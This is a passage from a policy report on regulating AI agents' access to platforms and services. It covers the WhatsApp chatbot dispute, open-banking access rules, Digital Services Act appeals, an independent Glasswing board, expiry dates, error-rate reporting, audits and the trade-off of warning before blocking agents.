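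On 24 December 2025 the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy while it investigated (*A576*, 2025). In March 2026 Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The European Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban, and on 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

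In public, Meta cited capacity more than security. Chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", a spokesperson said in Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). But the AGCM records that OpenAI had offered to share the infrastructure's running costs. Elcano, the Spanish company behind Luzia, had asked Meta to exempt some kinds of message. Neither proposal succeeded. Elcano also said it saw no intrinsic difference between a chatbot conversation and any other on WhatsApp.

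The Commission rejected Meta's capacity defence, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, its competition chief, Ribera (2026), said that Meta had given "no convincing justification" and only had to return to its earlier practice. A security defence might do better, because charging for the cost or limiting traffic can solve an operator's capacity problem but would not make a dangerous agent safe.

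AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots* reports that Meta also argued WhatsApp isn't a key channel for chatbots, because people can find them in app stores and on websites. Elcano's experience suggests that it is a key channel for small companies. When Elcano tried in 2024 to move Luzia's users from WhatsApp to a separate app, its monthly users fell by 50–60%. OpenAI said that almost everyone who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp used it only there. Both companies wanted the order, so they had reason to stress their losses.

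Meta's complaint about cost is stronger. It told the Associated Press that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (Kelvin Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). A fee covering Meta's real costs would answer this complaint, but somebody would have to check those costs. Turkey's competition board ordered Meta to admit rivals without making their service "practically or economically unviable", according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*.

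ChatGPT was back on WhatsApp by July, as t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026) reported. The Commission's order lasts until it decides the main case, or June 2029 at the latest. Meta said it would appeal.

### How access duties fail

Outside Italy, the exclusion lasted from January to June, even though the Commission used its emergency procedure. Its ordinary antitrust investigations take almost four years on average, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*. A start-up that loses its main route to customers may not survive that long. Courts can also suspend emergency orders. In 2001, an EU judge suspended a Commission order requiring IMS Health, a supplier of drug-sales data, to license its data format to competitors.

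The WhatsApp case was also easier than most disputes over agents would be. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that authorities can establish abuse more easily when a company withdraws access it once gave. If the company never gave access, they generally have to show that competitors can't operate without it. Either way, they must show that the company dominates a market, which would be hard for a shop or a single bank and uncertain for a network that serves a fifth of the web.

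The EU also has a law for gatekeepers, the Digital Markets Act, but its list of duties is fixed. The law firm Steptoe says in its Mondaq analysis that none of them properly fitted AI assistants on WhatsApp. The law does cover phones, and in July 2026 the Commission used it to set binding terms for how Google must treat AI assistants on Android, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*.

Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, argues that competition law can't solve the problem, because it deals only with monopolies and platforms of all kinds refuse agents. He wants people to have a general right to access their data and the systems they depend on with any tools they choose. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents. The ACCESS Act, a US Senate bill he supports, is narrower. It would require large platforms to build interfaces that let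 outside agents examine, and potentially remove, the personal data a platform holds.

A general right of access would have to exclude harmful agents, but the right would be worth little if operators alone decided which agents were harmful.

### Access to bank accounts

European banking law deals with that problem by licensing the companies that want access. Since 2018, banks in the EU have had to let licensed firms read a customer's payment account and start payments from it if the customer agrees. A bank can refuse a firm because of fraud or unauthorised access, but it must have evidence, normally tell the customer why, and report the refusal to its regulator.

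Customers usually have to confirm each payment with a second check, such as a fingerprint or a code on their phone, so an AI agent could prepare most payments but not complete them alone. But since 2022 Britain's largest banks have had to let licensed firms move money automatically between a customer's own accounts, within limits the customer sets. An agent could use this access to move idle cash into a savings account. JPMorgan is testing its own tool for a similar job.

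American customers have less protection. A 2010 law gives consumers a right to their financial data, and defines a consumer to include an agent or representative acting for an individual. Congress was thinking of people, so whether software qualifies is open to argument. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that required banks to share the data free of charge with firms that customers had authorised. Banks sued, the bureau reopened the rule, and in October 2025 a federal judge barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it.

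Even in full force, the American rule would cover reading data but not moving money. Most of the banks that blocked agents in October 2026 still offer or plan read-only access, so the rule would mainly stop them from charging for it. To get a licence to initiate payments, a European firm needs €50,000 of capital and insurance or a similar guarantee. A bank's large competitors can easily afford this, but a hobbyist can't.

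### Notice, reasons and appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people a way to contest a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. It limits the power to exclude, and it works in stages:

1. The platform tells the user what it did, which rule or law it relied on, and whether it used automated tools.
2. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Software alone may not decide the complaint.
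3. If the complaint fails, the user can go to a certified dispute body outside the platform. Its decision doesn't bind the platform.
4. The user can still go to court.

Many complaints succeed. By the Commission's count, users challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in roughly the first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Outside bodies reversed about half of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok decisions in the disputes they closed in the first half of 2025. People mostly complain when they think they are right, so these rates are a poor guide to how often platforms err overall.

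The Act protects people who post content or hold accounts, so it doesn't protect visiting agents. A version for agents would require the network to tell Spoke's maker that it had classified Spoke as a scraper, what kind of evidence it used, and where to send a reply. The network would need to know whom to contact, so makers would have a reason to sign their agents' requests, but anonymous researchers would gain little.

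The European procedure has weaknesses that an agent version would probably share. Platforms generate most of the reasons for their decisions automatically, and the wording is often too general to contest. Small platforms are exempt from the complaint stage. A similar exemption would make sense for small businesses that block agents, such as corner shops, because they can't run an appeals office. It shouldn't cover a network that blocks agents for thousands of shops, since a company of that size can run one.

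### An independent board for Glasswing

In *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, Hall proposes turning Anthropic's Project Glasswing into an industry-wide body with its own board, funding and decision-making. He thinks OpenAI and other developers would be more willing to join if they didn't have to submit to a competitor. Hall is an academic who has advised technology companies and helped design Meta's Oversight Board.

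Hall looks at industries that have policed themselves and finds that self-regulation works best when independent experts do the assessing, firms lose a lot by staying out, nearly all of them take part, and a regulator, insurer or court backs the results. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, for instance, every American nuclear utility joined a common safety institute.

He doesn't think the AI industry needs a new law to get started. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it. The advertising industry's privacy scheme works this way and has taken more than 120 compliance actions.

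The most worrying part of Hall's proposal is how it would press developers to join. He suggests that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could refuse to distribute models that lack the body's approval. All three are Glasswing partners, and together they would have a power over AI developers that none of them has alone. That would strengthen Singh's antitrust objection to the project. Hall himself warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel in which established companies withhold licences from competitors. He also notes that nuclear power stagnated for decades in the United States even as its safety record improved.

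He mainly wants the body to test models before release. If it also decided which defenders got access, it would limit Anthropic's power to exclude them, especially if small hospitals and security firms had seats on the board. But Anthropic would still run the model, so it could see what members did with it and switch it off.

### Expiry dates

A time limit forces whoever holds an emergency power to justify it again or lose it. Time limits can apply to the power to disable systems, as when a shutdown order lapses unless a court confirms it, and to exclusive access. Anthropic could have said in April 2026 when security firms outside Glasswing would be able to apply for access. Those firms had to wait until October without knowing the date.

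Holders of emergency powers often renew them routinely. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, yet presidents have been extending the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. An expiry date therefore works better if someone other than the holder must approve any extension.

A fixed date for lifting restrictions on a model with dangerous skills could also fall before defenders had patched the worst flaws. The rules could let a developer extend the restrictions if it published how many flaws its partners had found and how many they had fixed.

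### Error rates and audits

The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may err. A network that screens agents could do the same, but a single average would hide the worst cases. Suppose a million harmless visits reach a network. (All numbers are invented.)

- Well-known agents make 990,000 of them, and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1%, or 990.
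- Little-known agents make 10,000, and the filter wrongly blocks 60%, or 6,000.
- Overall, the filter wrongly blocks 6,990 visits, or 0.7%.

The network could truthfully report an error rate below 1% while little-known agents failed more often than they succeeded, so it would need to publish separate rates for large and small agents.

It would also have to find out which blocks were mistakes. One way is to let a random sample of flagged visits through to low-risk pages and watch what the visitors do. In the earlier example of a million visits, the screening flagged 29,300, of which 68% were harmless. A 1% sample would be 293 visits, enough to estimate the harmless share to within about five or six percentage points. About 198 of those visits would be harmless and 95 harmful. A shop could tolerate that many harmful visits on a catalogue page, but a bank could not on a transfer page.

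Operators that measure their own errors also choose how errors are defined, so an outside party should check their measurements. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Each platform picks its own auditor, which may have an interest in being rehired. The Open Markets Institute calls for mandatory audits of AI agents, which would cover the agents that platforms run.

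An audit is also the only measure here that does much to limit the power to observe. An auditor can check what a network records about each agent, how long it keeps the records and who reads them. Copying the records creates another place they can leak from, so auditors should inspect them on the operator's premises where possible. They could also send test agents through the network without announcing them, for the same reason that investigators' bots can't identify themselves.

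### What Spoke's maker could do under each rule

| Rule | What the firm could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access duty under competition law | Complain that the network is abusing a dominant position | It has to prove dominance, and may wait years |
| Licensed access, as in banking | Show a licence that the network must accept unless it can document a risk | The licence may cost more than Spoke earns |
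| Notice, reasons and appeal | Learn the reason on Monday, send evidence, and have a person review it | The reason may be vague, and an outside body's ruling may not bind the network |
| Independent board | Appeal to people who don't work for the network | Makers of rival agents may sit on the board |
| Expiry date | Wait for the block to lapse unless the network finds new evidence | The network may renew it automatically |
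| Published error rates | Show that the filter often misjudges small agents | The figures don't prove that it misjudged Spoke |
| Outside audit | Report the block to the auditor as a case to test | The result may arrive after the firm has closed |

Spoke's maker needs an answer within days and is likely to get one only by appealing to the network. Competition law would help more if the network kept blocking Spoke to favour its own agent, because an appeal can't easily change a deliberate policy.

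### When notice helps harmful agents

Fraudsters can also use notice and appeals. A warning gives them time to finish what they are doing, and a detailed reason helps them avoid the filter next time. The Digital Services Act partly allows for this, because it doesn't require platforms to give reasons when they remove deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, such as spam. A network could name the kind of behaviour it objected to but keep the exact signals secret or show them only to an outside reviewer.

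The cost of a warning depends on how long an appeal would otherwise take. Suppose a network wants to block 100 agents, of which 60 are harmless and 40 harmful. It can warn them all 24 hours ahead, in which case the harmless ones clear up the mistake in time, or it can block them at once and take three days over appeals. (These numbers are also invented.)

- Warning first gives harmful agents 40 × 24 = 960 more hours of access.
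- Blocking first costs harmless agents 60 × 72 = 4,320 hours of work.

Giving a warning before cutting off an agent's access is better only if leaving a harmful agent connected for an hour does less than 4.5 times as much damage as cutting off a harmless one for an hour. That may be true of agents that read catalogues, but it is unlikely to be true of agents that move money.

If the network decided appeals in six hours, blocking first would cut off harmless agents for only 360 hours in total. Warning first would be better only if an hour of a harmful agent's activity did less than 0.375 times as much damage as an hour of blocking a harmless one, which is unlikely even in a catalogue. Fast appeals therefore give harmless agents most of the protection of a warning without giving attackers extra time.

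Fast appeals need reviewers who work at night and at weekends, and fraudsters will send them false evidence. Platforms in the EU may temporarily stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly file baseless ones, and a network could do the same or require a small refundable deposit. Reviewers will still let some harmful agents back in, so the network could at first restrict reinstated agents to reading, as sites can with unknown agents.
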